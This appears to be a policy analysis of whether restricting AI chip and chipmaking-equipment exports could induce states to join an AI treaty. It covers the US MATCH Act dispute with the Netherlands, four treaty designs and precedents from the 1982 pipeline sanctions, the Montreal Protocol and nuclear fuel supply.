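Nearly every party present backed a motion against the bill that day. They accepted that the two countries share security concerns about chip technology but called the bill unacceptable in its current form, according to Nieuws.nl's *Kamer roept Amerikaans Congres op om Match Act niet aan te nemen* (2026). Parliament then took the unusual step of writing directly to Congress to warn that the law would replace partnership with coercion, as Nieuws.nl's *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS exportbeperkingen ASML te stoppen* (2026) reported on 3 December. The next day Prime Minister Rob Jetten said the cabinet would send a letter too, according to Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML* (2026).

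Other European leaders have sided with the Dutch. Speaking beside Jetten in Paris, President Macron said Europe must show solidarity with a member state under economic pressure, though he did not name the United States. Reuters' *Dutch PM calls proposed US curbs on chipmaking exports to China* (2026) adds that Dutch and European officials expect the bill to speed up China's development of rival technology. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said export controls between allies should rest on consultation and mutual agreement, according to Xinhua's *Le PM néerlandais critique le projet américain de nouvelles restrictions* (2026). Xinhua is a Chinese state agency, and Beijing benefits from publicising the split.

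Japan would face the same demand. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* names Nikon and Canon alongside ASML as the bill's main targets. The Japanese government also has to consider Chinese retaliation. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had threatened Japan over tighter chip controls, and that Toyota feared losing access to critical minerals.

The bill's sponsors reply that partial controls don't work, because China buys machines before each new restriction takes effect and then relies on foreign engineers to keep them running. *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (2026), from Congressman Michael Baumgartner's office, presents the bill as a way to close such gaps. *H.R. 8170/S. 4281, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware* (2026), from FDD Action, which endorses the bill, says the gap is between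 American and allied rules.

China's rush to buy Dutch and Japanese machines before the 2023 controls supports the sponsors on this point. But the bill's deadlines would give China time for another rush. At the recent rate of 45 DUV machines a year, China would import about 30 in 240 days and 37 in 300, more than its new domestic manufacturer plans to build in 2027. Both texts require officials, before extending the deadline, to report what they have done to prevent stockpiling.

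The sponsors also want to protect American toolmakers, which lose Chinese orders to Dutch and Japanese rivals when only the United States restricts sales. The House text forbids any extension that would harm American companies' technology leadership relative to allied companies. That gives the Dutch government some reason to suspect that the bill is partly about market share.

The Dutch have accepted costly restrictions before, starting with EUV machines. In September 2024 they took over Washington's licensing of two older immersion models. Dutch officials seem more willing to restrict ASML when they issue the licences themselves. But with so much revenue at stake, it is hard to tell how much of the current objection is about sovereignty and how much is about money.

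### The Soviet gas pipeline dispute of 1982

The United States has tried to control European exports to a rival before. In the early 1980s, West German, French, Italian and British companies had contracts to supply equipment for a pipeline to bring Siberian gas to Western Europe. Many relied on American technology, especially turbine rotors designed by General Electric. After Poland's government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan blamed the Soviet Union and stopped American exports of oil and gas equipment to it.

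On 18 June 1982 he extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms that used American technology under licence, including contracts they had already signed. The European Community replied that this broke international law, because Washington had no right to regulate European companies acting in Europe.

European governments then told their companies to deliver. France ordered Dresser France, which belonged to a Texas company, to ship its compressors, and Britain used a 1980 law to forbid several firms from obeying the American ban. Washington punished companies that delivered by cutting off their access to American oil and gas technology. In September a court in The Hague ordered Sensor Nederland, an American-owned firm, to fulfil its contract despite the ban.

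Reagan withdrew the sanctions on 13 November, less than five months after extending them. He announced that the allies had agreed to work towards a common policy on trade with the Soviet bloc, but France denied that it had agreed. The pipeline was delivering gas to Western Europe by 1984.

Europeans had also complained that the United States continued to sell grain to the Soviet Union while asking them to give up industrial contracts. The political scientist Lisa Martin argued in *Coercive Cooperation* (1992) that other states join sanctions more readily when the leading state visibly bears costs itself. Washington has a similar problem now, since it has offered China Nvidia's H200 chips while Congress considers ending ASML's sales there. Whatever the effect on China's dependence, the United States would be gaining sales while the Netherlands lost them.

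ASML needs a continuing supply of American parts, which gives the United States an advantage it lacked in 1982. General Electric had shipped some rotors to Europe before the ban, and a French company had a licence to make more. But the president could end the 1982 measures without Congress, whereas the MATCH Act would put the controls into law. If the Dutch refused to align, a president who wanted to settle the dispute might need Congress to change the law.

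### Whether allied firms are removing American parts

The best-documented case of a firm designing out American parts is Alcatel's satellites after 1999. The evidence for chipmaking machines is thin, with no well-documented case of ASML or Tokyo Electron redesigning a machine to avoid American parts. American equipment makers have warned that foreign competitors will stop using American components, but they also want looser export rules.

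Some American parts have substitutes. Gigaphoton, a Japanese company, makes DUV light sources that compete with Cymer's. An equipment maker could escape the usual 25% rule by replacing enough American parts to fall below the threshold. Under the MATCH Act, it would have to remove every American part and every chip made with American tools or software, which no maker of advanced machines could do soon. But the bill would also give European governments a stronger reason to fund alternatives over a decade or more.

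Eight companies, including ASML, Airbus, Siemens and the French AI developer Mistral, founded the Tech Creators Coalition, partly to reduce Europe's technological dependence. Jetten and Macron hosted its first summit on 2 December. The coalition has not yet shown that it can replace American chip components.

### What a treaty coalition would need from suppliers

A coalition that withheld machines or chips to win treaty members would first have to share the losses. ASML keeps about half its revenue after the direct costs of production, so compensating it for $9 billion of lost sales might cost $4.5 billion. Washington gets 25% of the revenue from Nvidia's H200 sales to China, so $18 billion of sales would cover that, but Beijing has been reluctant to allow the purchases. The coalition would need a more reliable source of money, or guaranteed orders for ASML from chipmakers elsewhere.

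Common licensing would address much of the Dutch objection about sovereignty. From 1950 to 1994 the United States and its allies coordinated controls on exports to communist countries through a committee called CoCom. They agreed on lists of restricted goods, but each government licensed its own firms. Exceptions for the most sensitive goods needed unanimous consent. National enforcement sometimes failed, as in the 1980s, when Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied the Soviet Union with equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. A treaty coalition would need a different rule for exports to its own members, because under unanimity a single supplier could block chips that the others had promised.

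The suppliers would also have to agree on what would end the restrictions. Under the MATCH Act, an ally can get American controls on its exports lifted by adopting its own, but China cannot get them lifted by joining an AI treaty. The bill would help the supplier states deny China machines, but it would make it harder for a president to offer access in return for membership. Dutch and Japanese leaders might find it easier to defend lost sales at home if those sales could resume once China joined.

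## Proposals that make chip access depend on treaty membership

No government can yet get chips by joining an AI treaty, but researchers have proposed terms for such an arrangement since 2023. Four of these proposals are detailed enough to compare.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes jurisdictional certification. An international organisation would check how well each country regulates its AI companies, and members would trade freely in AI goods only with countries that pass. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) combines regulation with a commitment to share the benefits of AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

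The fourth design is a complete treaty text that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation whose researchers think AI far more capable than people would probably cause human extinction if companies built it with current methods.

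| Design | Who may buy chips | What a member must do | Who checks | What a non-party loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdictional certification | Certified states, if suppliers' other export rules allow it | License large AI models, the companies that train them and data centres | An International AI Organization, which audits governments | Chips, and the right to sell AI products to members |
| Chips for Peace | Most states that accept the package | Regulate the most advanced AI, share its benefits and help enforce export controls | Experts from a central organisation, and other members | Chips, large amounts of rented compute and high-risk models |
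| Secure Chips Agreement | States with certified AI regulation | Meet international safeguards and track their chips | An International AI Agency, which monitors companies and data centres | Large quantities of the most advanced AI chips |
| MIRI draft | Members | Stop large training runs and some research, and open data centres to inspectors | A technical body under a council of the United States and China | AI chips, chipmaking equipment and free trade in other modern chips |

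The first three designs let companies keep building more capable AI under supervision. The MIRI draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. A Gulf state that joined could still earn money by running existing models, but it would lose its customers for large-scale training. It would therefore have to value chips more to join MIRI's treaty than to join one of the others.

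Staying outside MIRI's treaty would also be more dangerous, because members could respond to a project aimed at superintelligence with sanctions, cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military force. The draft would restrict ordinary chips as well as AI chips. Members would need authorisation to sell a non-party any chip of the 28 nm generation or newer, which includes the processors in phones. Belfield would restrict only the most advanced AI chips, which make up less than 1% of chips below 7 nm.

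### Auditing governments or inspecting data centres

Under jurisdictional certification, each government would license AI companies and data centres, and the international organisation would audit the government. The organisation could refuse to certify a country whose rules were too lax or unenforced, according to GovAI's summary of the plan, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*. Auditing governments instead of companies would keep foreign officials away from trade secrets, which matters to countries with leading AI companies.

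Auditing national regulators is a weak defence against haven states. A government that wants to attract forbidden projects can pass a strict law and then not enforce it, and auditors who see mainly the regulator's work might take a long time to notice. Belfield's agency would monitor companies and large data centres more directly. It would start with remote checks that show whether a chip is busy without revealing what it is computing, and might later send inspectors. The MIRI draft requires continuous on-site checks of every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025.

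Trager and colleagues offer smaller countries a middle course in which a government without its own experts could ask the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf, and would then only have to punish those that broke the rules. Suppliers could make this monitoring a condition of large deliveries to a state they did not fully trust.

Certification could also make the suppliers' threat more credible. Trager and colleagues suggest that a country should have to write the trade restrictions into its own law before it can be certified. A government that wanted to sell to a non-party would then have to change its law and risk losing its certification, so it should be more likely to keep to a joint threat. But if a major market left the agreement, other members might abandon the requirement too.

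### Why the MIRI draft treats chips and factories differently

Article VI of the MIRI draft sets separate rules for AI chips and for the machines that make them. Chip sales between members have a presumption of approval, so the technical body should allow them unless it has a reason to refuse. Sales of chips or machines to non-parties have a presumption of denial.

Transfers of chipmaking machines are not approved by default, even between members. Each one needs the consent of every member of the Executive Council, which initially means the United States and China. The council has to consider whether the receiving state might divert the equipment or leave the treaty. Scher and colleagues explain that a state could otherwise join, build a chip industry and withdraw. It could then keep making new chips, whereas any chips it had imported would lose most of their value within a few years.

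The rule covers transfers within a member state as well as between members. Read literally, it would bar a Chinese toolmaker from delivering a machine for making AI chips to SMIC without American consent, and an American toolmaker from supplying Intel without China's. This would protect the suppliers' leverage better than any export control, because China would have agreed to let the United States block the growth of its chip industry. But China has spent heavily to escape that kind of dependence, which gives it a reason to refuse. The United States is also unlikely to welcome a Chinese veto over equipment for American factories.

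A narrower rule would be easier to accept. It could restrict machine sales only for members without advanced chip factories, and leave the United States and China to negotiate limits on their own production. That would still stop a Gulf state from joining the treaty, building chip factories and then leaving, but it would not slow China's efforts to replace foreign technology.

### Renting compute from abroad

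A non-party that cannot buy chips may still be able to rent them, and the four designs handle this differently. Under the MIRI draft, companies in non-party states could keep renting chips in members' data centres, where inspectors would check that nobody used them for forbidden training. Scher and colleagues add that members could ban such rentals if necessary. O'Keefe would extend export controls to large amounts of cloud computing. Trager and colleagues would forbid licensed data centres from serving unlicensed AI companies or projects, wherever the customer was based. Belfield relies mainly on cloud providers reporting large computing jobs to governments.

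MIRI's rule is good for safety, since inspectors can see rented chips and the owner can switch them off, but it weakens the incentive to join. A government that only wants AI for its hospitals and schools could rent what it needs and stay outside the treaty, so its replaceable share s would be close to one. A state that wants to host data centres commercially would still lose almost all of that business, because its customers would rent in member states instead.

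A ban on rentals would put more pressure on the first kind of state, but it would also push that state towards buying Chinese chips that inspectors could not see. A non-party that rents a modest amount of supervised compute is less dangerous to the coalition than one that buys its own, so the coalition would do better to permit small rentals and reserve large ones for members.

### How a Gulf state might join

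Marsa is an imaginary Gulf emirate with cheap gas and 10,000 H100-equivalents installed. It wants 390,000 more over three years, about as much computing power as 100,000 of Nvidia's current chips. It is applying to join an agreement that combines parts of the four designs. China is not a member.

Marsa first sends its AI laws and a register of its chips to the agreement's organisation. The MIRI draft would give it 120 days to list the location, type and number of chips in every cluster above the 16-chip limit, along with serial numbers where available. Three standard eight-chip servers in one building would be over the limit. Marsa has no AI regulator, so it asks the organisation to monitor its data centres.

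Inspectors compare the register with manufacturers' sales records and find that 300 chips are missing. If access is all or nothing, they have to reject Marsa or overlook the problem. With graded access, they can give it provisional status while it looks for the chips. In the meantime, Marsa could rent compute abroad or buy chips with deliberately slow connections between them. Belfield suggests suppliers could sell such chips to states they would not trust with ordinary ones, because slow connections make it hard to combine chips into a large training cluster.

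Marsa passes certification, but it still needs an export licence. Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary for chip exports but not sufficient, since governments also restrict exports for other reasons. Marsa could therefore reform its laws and still be refused chips because the United States disliked its foreign policy. MIRI's presumption of approval is a stronger assurance, but the technical body must still authorise each transfer, and either the United States or China can veto its decisions. A presumption of approval also does not oblige any company to sell, so when AI chips are scarce, Marsa could hold a valid licence and still wait behind American buyers.

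A firm promise of supply would increase the suppliers' leverage without requiring a new threat. Suppose Marsa has an 80% chance of losing its chips if it stays outside the treaty and a 30% chance if it joins, so p is 0.5. If the suppliers committed to licensing members' orders within 60 days and reserved part of each year's output for them, Marsa's risk as a member might fall to 10%, which would raise p to 0.7. In the earlier example, where a cut-off cost a state $35 billion over five years, the promise would make membership worth another $7 billion. It would also give Marsa less reason to look for other sellers.

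The suppliers deliver the chips in yearly instalments because installed chips are hard to take back. The table compares two schedules that each provide 390,000 H100-equivalents over three years. In the growing schedule, deliveries increase 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent growth in world sales of AI compute.

| Year | Growing schedule: next delivery | Already delivered | Equal schedule: next delivery | Already delivered |
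|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40,000 | 0 | 130,000 | 0 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 40,000 | 130,000 | 130,000 |
| 3 | 250,000 | 140,000 | 130,000 | 260,000 |
| 4 | 625,000 | 390,000 | 130,000 | 390,000 |

On the growing schedule, each delivery is larger than all the previous ones combined, so Marsa always has more to lose than it has gained. On the equal schedule, by the fourth year Marsa has three times as many chips as the next delivery would bring. The Executive Council in MIRI's proposal could limit world chip production to replacements and modest growth, which would put every member on something like the equal schedule. A treaty that slows AI therefore weakens the threat to stop deliveries and has to rely more on inspectors.

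In the second year, a data centre operator in Marsa rents 10,000 H100-equivalents to a foreign company, which secretly trains a model above the treaty's limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that this many chips would reach the MIRI limit of 10²⁴ operations in 1.2 days. The draft gives a government 36 hours to acknowledge another member's concern and five days to explain, so the run would be over before the first deadline, and only monitoring inside the data centre could stop it.

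Belfield notes that several governments have instead used 10²⁶ operations as the level at which an AI model needs extra scrutiny. At the same speed, a run of that size would take about 117 days. Inspectors would have time to find it, and a threat to suspend deliveries might persuade Marsa to shut it down. A lower limit prevents more training but gives suppliers less time to pressure a country into stopping a run in progress.

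Marsa's penalty should depend on whether its government was involved. Punishing only the operator spares hospitals and universities, but the owner can start again under another name. Punishing the whole country gives the government a strong reason to police its companies, but harms buyers who did nothing wrong. Under the licensing system of Trager and colleagues, Marsa would first withdraw the operator's licence. If it failed to, the organisation would withdraw Marsa's certificate and everyone in the country would lose access to chips.

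Smaller penalties can also deter more than large ones if suppliers are more likely to impose them. Suppose the next delivery is worth $1 billion to Marsa above its price. If there is only a 20% chance that the suppliers would cancel all of it over a first offence, because they would lose the sale and anger a friendly government, the expected penalty is $200 million. If there is an 80% chance that they would cancel half of it, the expected penalty is $400 million.

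Once Marsa complies again, the members can reassess it, as Belfield proposes. But its existing chips will have kept running throughout, unless the suppliers can switch them off remotely.

### Haves and have-nots

Critics say the nuclear treaty divides the world into states that are allowed to have a dangerous capability and states that are not, and Belfield expects them to say the same about a Secure Chips Agreement. Large chip importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent the conditions. Belfield replies that American export controls already restrict the world market and will probably continue, but an agreement would at least give excluded states a way to gain access.

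The reply works best for China, which is now denied the most advanced chips. It is weaker for a Gulf state that can already get chips through a bilateral deal, since the agreement might add conditions to that supply. The state would want something in return, such as more chips or a more reliable licence.

O'Keefe's answer is benefit-sharing, in which the countries that gain most from AI would help others with cheap access to models, computing capacity, training or cash. The recipients would take the lead in deciding what they needed. Trager and colleagues would put states without leading AI industries on the organisation's board. *Seizing Global AI Regulation*, a Harvard JOLT Digest comment on Chips for Peace, considers the opposite problem, which is what the United States would gain by sharing its technology with countries that might contribute nothing. It argues that China could otherwise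 make the offer first and build its own group of allies.

Of the four proposals, the MIRI draft gives smaller states the least say. Its Executive Council can amend the treaty without their consent, so Marsa might join on one set of terms and later be bound by another. But the draft's limit on training also applies to the United States and China, which makes it the most equal of the four in that respect. Belfield would let the United States and its allies run a joint project to build the most advanced AI while other countries accepted supervision. A Gulf state might find a ban that binds everyone easier to defend at home, even if it had to give up more.

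### Members that pass chips on

A member could use its privileged access to buy chips for non-members. Belfield replies that export controls already create this temptation and that most assessments found smuggling to be small. Epoch AI later estimated that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's compute, which makes the second point outdated. If smugglers can move that many chips through countries that need licences, they could move more through members that get licences almost automatically.

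Belfield's plan contains a better answer, a registry that tracks each advanced chip from the factory to its destruction. It could begin with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Each owner would be responsible for a chip until the next owner took over, and auditors would check a random sample. The MIRI draft adds 14 days' notice of every transfer and counts broken chips as working until officials certify their destruction, so no one could account for missing chips just by claiming they were scrapped.

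Benefit-sharing creates a related danger because, as O'Keefe warns, a state could accept shared chips and models, then leave the agreement and keep them. Access to models running in another country is the safest benefit on O'Keefe's list to offer, because the provider can end it. Chips in the recipient's own data centres are worth more to its government but are much harder to recover.

Diversion would matter less if China were a member. A chip smuggled from Marsa to China would then still be in a country with inspectors. In an agreement without China, the same chip would go to the suppliers' main rival, so the members would have to watch one another's ports more closely.

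### China as a seller outside the agreement

Once China has chips to spare, a state that refuses to join can buy from Huawei. A rule against undercutting bars each member from selling what another has refused to supply. It can stop non-parties from shopping around among members, but it does not bind China. O'Keefe accepts that Chips for Peace would be "seriously weakened" if China built an independent chip industry and remained outside.

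Import restrictions would help because they do not depend on who makes the chips. Under Trager and colleagues' plan, Marsa could fill its data centres with Huawei's Ascend chips and still be unable to sell AI services to Europe or the United States. In the earlier example, a threat made after a three-year delay was $2 billion too small to make the state join. If the state would also lose $2 billion a year in AI exports for five years, with p still at one half, the threat would be worth $5 billion more and the state would join.

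Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control at a border than physical goods. An importer might not know that a translation or a piece of engineering work came from an AI system in Marsa. The restrictions would also do little to a state that sold mainly to China. But the large markets will probably stay attractive after the chip monopoly ends, so a coalition that expects to lose the monopoly has good reason to prepare import rules now.

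The other response is to bring China in. JOLT Digest recommends inviting countries that could become technologically independent, even if they do not share American values, because excluding them could lead to a rival coalition. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, in an essay on countries outside its proposed agreement, argues that if China, the United States and their close allies all joined, it would be virtually impossible for anyone else to make state-of-the-art AI chips. Chip access would then give every other country a strong incentive to join.

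Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to sign a treaty because both have come to fear superintelligence, though they accept that neither is worried enough yet. In their design, the offer of chips brings in other countries after these two have agreed. Belfield proposes starting with an agreement among American allies, which China could join later by accepting its safeguards. That agreement could begin sooner, but its members would have to recruit potential haven states while China was still free to make them a better offer.

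## Whether trade restrictions have brought states into treaties before

Governments have used trade restrictions to support treaties on the ozone layer, nuclear weapons and chemical weapons. Nearly every state has joined all three, but many had other reasons to do so.

### What the Montreal Protocol denied to outsiders

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects life on Earth from ultraviolet light. The most important were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and to clean circuit boards.

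Article 4 restricts members' trade with non-parties. The rules in this table come from the original text, the UN Environment Programme's *Article 4*, and the outcomes from the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997).

| Trade with non-parties | Rule in 1987 | What members later did |
|---|---|---|
| Importing the chemicals | Ban within a year of the protocol taking effect | Banned imports from January 1990 |
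| Exporting the chemicals | Ban for developing-country members from 1993 | Extended the ban to all members |
| Importing products that contain them, such as refrigerators | Draw up a list within three years, then ban | Agreed a list of six product types, which took effect in May 1992 |
| Importing products made with them, such as electronics | Study within five years whether a ban was feasible | Decided in 1993 that it was not |
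| Exporting technology to make or use them | Discourage it, and give no new subsidies | Kept the rule |

An accounting rule added to the pressure. The protocol limits each member's consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. From 1993, members could no longer subtract exports to non-members, so a member that sold 100 tonnes to a non-member used up 100 tonnes of its own allowance. This gave exporters a reason to urge their customers' governments to join.

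Article 4 also has an exemption, still in UNEP's current text, that lets a non-party keep trading if it reports its data and the members find that it obeys the protocol's limits. An AI treaty would probably need a similar clause for Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips but cannot join UN treaties.

### How each new member strengthened the threat

Without trade restrictions, each government would prefer to let others pay for protecting the ozone layer. The economist Scott Barrett explains in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that trade sanctions on non-members can change this, because once enough countries have joined a treaty, each remaining country does better by joining too.

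Suppose a country trades equally with 100 others, and losing any one of these markets costs it 1. Obeying the treaty costs it 20. If n of the others have joined, staying out costs it n. Joining costs 20 plus the loss of trade with the 100 − n countries still outside, so it gains by joining if

n > 20 + (100 − n)

or n > 60. With 59 members nobody else wants to join, and with 61 everybody does. If the richer members pay the full cost of obeying the treaty, the threshold falls to 50.

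Trade bans also hurt the countries that impose them, so outsiders might doubt that members will really impose one. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that the Montreal Protocol's threat to ban trade was credible because of leakage. If members cut their output while trading freely with outsiders, production would move abroad and the ozone layer would benefit much less. A trade ban prevented this, so members had their own reason to impose it.

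The import ban on CFCs took effect in 1990, when South Korea, India and China were all still outside the treaty, so Barrett's claim that members never had to impose the restrictions is too simple. His claim is truer of the restrictions on products, since the main producers had joined by the time these would have mattered.

Haven states would undermine an AI treaty in the same way, so its members would have a reason to withhold chips even if this also hurt them. But each country that joined the Montreal Protocol strengthened its trade threat by closing another market to outsiders. A Gulf state that joined an AI treaty would not strengthen the chip threat, because it is not an important source of chips. The supplier states' threat is already at full strength before any buyer joins, and it weakens as China's chipmaking improves.

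### Why South Korea, India and China joined

South Korea is the best evidence that the trade measures worked. Its CFC production rose from 36% of domestic consumption in 1989 to 52% in 1990, and the OECD thinks it could probably have become self-sufficient. Withholding CFCs would therefore have given members little leverage. But South Korea exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and it joined in 1992 after the protocol threatened its access to the American and European markets.

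Part of that threat turned out to be impractical. A year after South Korea joined, the protocol's technical panel reported that CFC solvents left no detectable trace in electronics, and members dropped the idea of banning goods made with CFCs. The possibility of a ban may have been enough to influence South Korea. Import restrictions on AI services would face the same detection problem.

South Korea also had other reasons to join. Large international companies had announced they would give up CFCs, and developing countries had ten more years to comply. South Korea's consumption of CFCs and halons, a related group of chemicals, was 15% higher in 1994 than in 1986, so membership did not require immediate cuts.

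Trade restrictions and extra time to comply were not enough to bring most developing countries into the Montreal Protocol. Apart from Mexico, very few joined before 1990. India and China, with almost 40% of the world's population, wanted money before they would join. India was planning to expand its production and use of CFCs, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*.

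In 1990 members agreed to create a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs of complying. They set aside $160 million for 1991 to 1993, plus $80 million for when India and China joined. Membership then rose quickly, reaching 163 countries by 1997. The 24 countries still outside had only about 120 million people combined.

The OECD concludes that nobody can separate the effects of the fund and the trade measures, but suggests that the money first brought in India and China, and that the shrinking market outside the treaty then made membership worthwhile for almost everyone else. A run of countries joining does not prove this, however. In the model in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (Wagner, 2016), the net benefit of membership rises over time, so countries could join one after another without influencing each other.

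Barrett also justifies the payments on grounds of fairness. Some countries may harm the environment but have little interest in protecting it, and threatening them with sanctions can be unfair unless somebody covers their costs. A potential haven state that expects no benefit from limits on AI could make the same argument.

Paying states to join an AI treaty could cost much more than the ozone fund did. Governments had contributed $2.27 billion to the fund by July 2007. At the $40,000 a chip assumed earlier, that would buy about 57,000 Nvidia B300s, little more than half the number the imaginary emirate Marsa wanted.

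### Why cheap substitutes helped the ozone treaty

In 1987 American companies were selling more than $500 million of CFCs a year, and over $128 billion of installed equipment relied on them. Industries said there were no affordable alternatives. But DuPont, the main American producer, had announced in October 1986 that it could bring substitutes to market in volume within five years, given the right incentives.

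Alternatives to CFCs then came faster and more cheaply than companies had expected. In 1989 DuPont estimated that methods using no fluorocarbons would replace 32% of CFC use by 2000, but four years later it raised the estimate to 49%. Texas Instruments redesigned how it made electronics and saved over $300,000 a year on cleaning. Barrett adds that the makers of CFCs were also the companies best placed to sell the replacements, so the treaty gave them a new market to replace the one it closed.

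A Chinese replacement for Nvidia's chips makes it cheaper for states to stay out of an AI treaty, whereas a replacement for CFCs lowered the cost of obeying the CFC treaty. Withholding chips also reduces sales for companies in the supplier countries without giving them a new product to sell.

The ozone treaty also led to smuggling, because developing countries could still make CFCs legally while richer members phased them out. By 1997 smugglers were moving an estimated 20,000 tonnes a year, sometimes by labelling new CFCs as recycled. An AI treaty that gave some members better chips than others would create a similar opportunity for smuggling.

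### How the United States lost its monopoly on nuclear fuel

Nuclear fuel is a closer match for AI chips because the United States used the supply of something useful as leverage. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the isotope U-235, but most power reactors need fuel with 3 or 4%, and nuclear weapons need a much higher share. Enrichment plants raise that share and can produce uranium for either reactors or weapons. The United States hoped that countries that could buy American fuel would not build their own enrichment plants.

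The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, requires members without nuclear weapons not to acquire them and to accept international inspections of all their nuclear material. But the treaty let members sell reactors to non-members as long as inspectors could check those reactors and their fuel, even if the buyer closed its other nuclear plants to inspection.

American companies won 86% of reactor exports in the non-communist world between 1970 and 1973, but less than half between 1974 and 1979, according to *U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Policy* (1980), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office. The United States had also been the only supplier of uranium enrichment for those reactors. If the Clayton formula applied to reactors, with the same ε of 3, losing a supplier with 86% of the market would multiply a buyer's costs by 2.7, while losing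 one with 50% would multiply them by 1.4.

The Soviet Union began selling uranium enrichment to Western Europe in the early 1970s. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had agreed in 1970 to enrich uranium together through a company, Urenco, and France started a rival group, Eurodif, in 1973. In 1974 the US government stopped taking new enrichment orders because existing ones had filled its planned capacity.

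American officials knew they could lose their leverage as a nuclear supplier. In 1976 GAO urged Washington to use whatever leverage it had as the leading nuclear exporter, and predicted that joint controls would become "absolutely necessary" as the number of suppliers grew. A draft letter from that September, held by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library (1976), argued that the United States had to be a reliable and competitive supplier to achieve its aims.

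### Which customers accepted the 1978 terms

Congress tightened the terms of nuclear supply in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, after rival suppliers had already entered the market. The act promised "a reliable supply of nuclear fuel" to countries with policies against proliferation, and set out to encourage countries outside the NPT to ratify it (U.S. Congress, *Public Law 95-242*, 1978).

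A country without nuclear weapons now had to accept inspections of all its nuclear activities to keep buying American nuclear fuel and reactors. Washington also wanted a say in whether customers could reprocess used American fuel to separate out plutonium, which can go into new fuel or weapons. The act required the government to renegotiate existing agreements to add these conditions.

Australia, Canada, Finland, Norway and Sweden signed stricter agreements over the next several years, but all five had already joined the NPT. Egypt is a better example of a country that may have joined to get access to nuclear technology. It ratified the NPT in 1981 and signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States the same year.

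Countries that supply nuclear reactors have used reactor deals to press other states to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975 while Canada and the United States were pressing it to do so before they went ahead with reactor deals. North Korea joined in 1985 after the Soviet Union made membership a condition of supplying power reactors. These cases show that offering access to a technology can get a state to join a treaty, at least when it has few other suppliers.

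Customers with alternatives gave up less. The European Community agreed to discuss new terms but accepted no new agreement until 1995, and American presidents repeatedly waived the requirement so that exports could continue. India refused full inspections but still needed fuel for its American-built reactors at Tarapur, and in 1982 the United States agreed that France could supply the fuel instead. South Africa also refused full inspections. It bought fuel in Europe and enriched uranium at home, some of it for nuclear weapons.

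According to testimony summarised in GAO's *Implementation and Impact of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Act of 1978* (1981), NPT membership had grown since the act, and demand for enrichment and reprocessing technology was lower than expected. But some countries still refused to join or accept inspections, and other suppliers had sold sensitive equipment despite American objections.

### Whether American policy created its own rivals

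GAO's *Evaluation of Selected Features of U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Law and Policy* (November 1980) concluded that using American enrichment to influence other countries was "outdated and unrealistic". It described a buyers' market in which the US government's enrichment plants were running at about 40% of capacity, and found that countries could no longer use fuel services to dictate what others did.

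GAO also found that American suppliers had lost some sales because of their government's policy. Washington had not said clearly when it would claim the right to approve reprocessing, and some European governments cited this uncertainty in deciding not to buy American fuel and services. Slow export licensing added to their doubts. But two months earlier, in a study of exports, GAO had been unable to determine how much of the industry's decline was due to non-proliferation policy, because price, technology and politics also influenced buyers.

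The dates support a limited version of the charge against American policy. Urenco and Eurodif existed well before 1978, so the act cannot have created them, although it probably sent them some customers. The refusal of new orders in 1974 more likely caused early defections. Brazil had ordered an American reactor, and the halt put its fuel supply in doubt. In 1975 Brazil agreed to buy reactors and enrichment and reprocessing technology from West Germany.

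The United States had also helped its competitors directly, since some foreign reactor makers got their start with American technology. This history supports the earlier argument for selling treaty members chips but not chipmaking machines. Today's chip shortage resembles the 1974 halt, because a treaty member that waits years for a delivery has much the same reason to look for another supplier as one that fears being cut off.

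The United States had its strongest position in nuclear fuel before 1974 but did not require its customers to accept full inspections until 1978. It might have secured better terms by demanding inspections earlier, while buyers had no other supplier. But earlier demands might also have led European governments to build enrichment plants sooner, since they had already started planning them in 1970. It is unclear from the nuclear record which effect would have been larger.

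### Miller on countries that depend on the United States

*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) finds that threats of sanctions worked better than GAO's assessment suggests. Since the late 1970s, when Congress made American sanctions credible, they have failed to stop nuclear weapons programmes already under way, but the threat of them has deterred other countries from starting programmes.

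This success is easy to miss because of the selection effect that Drezner described. Countries that depend heavily on the United States for trade, aid or protection have the most to lose from sanctions, so they tend not to start weapons programmes. The countries that do start them are mostly those that depend least on the United States, and sanctions then fail against them. Miller tested this on data covering 1950 to 2000 and studied the South Korean and Taiwanese weapons programmes in detail.

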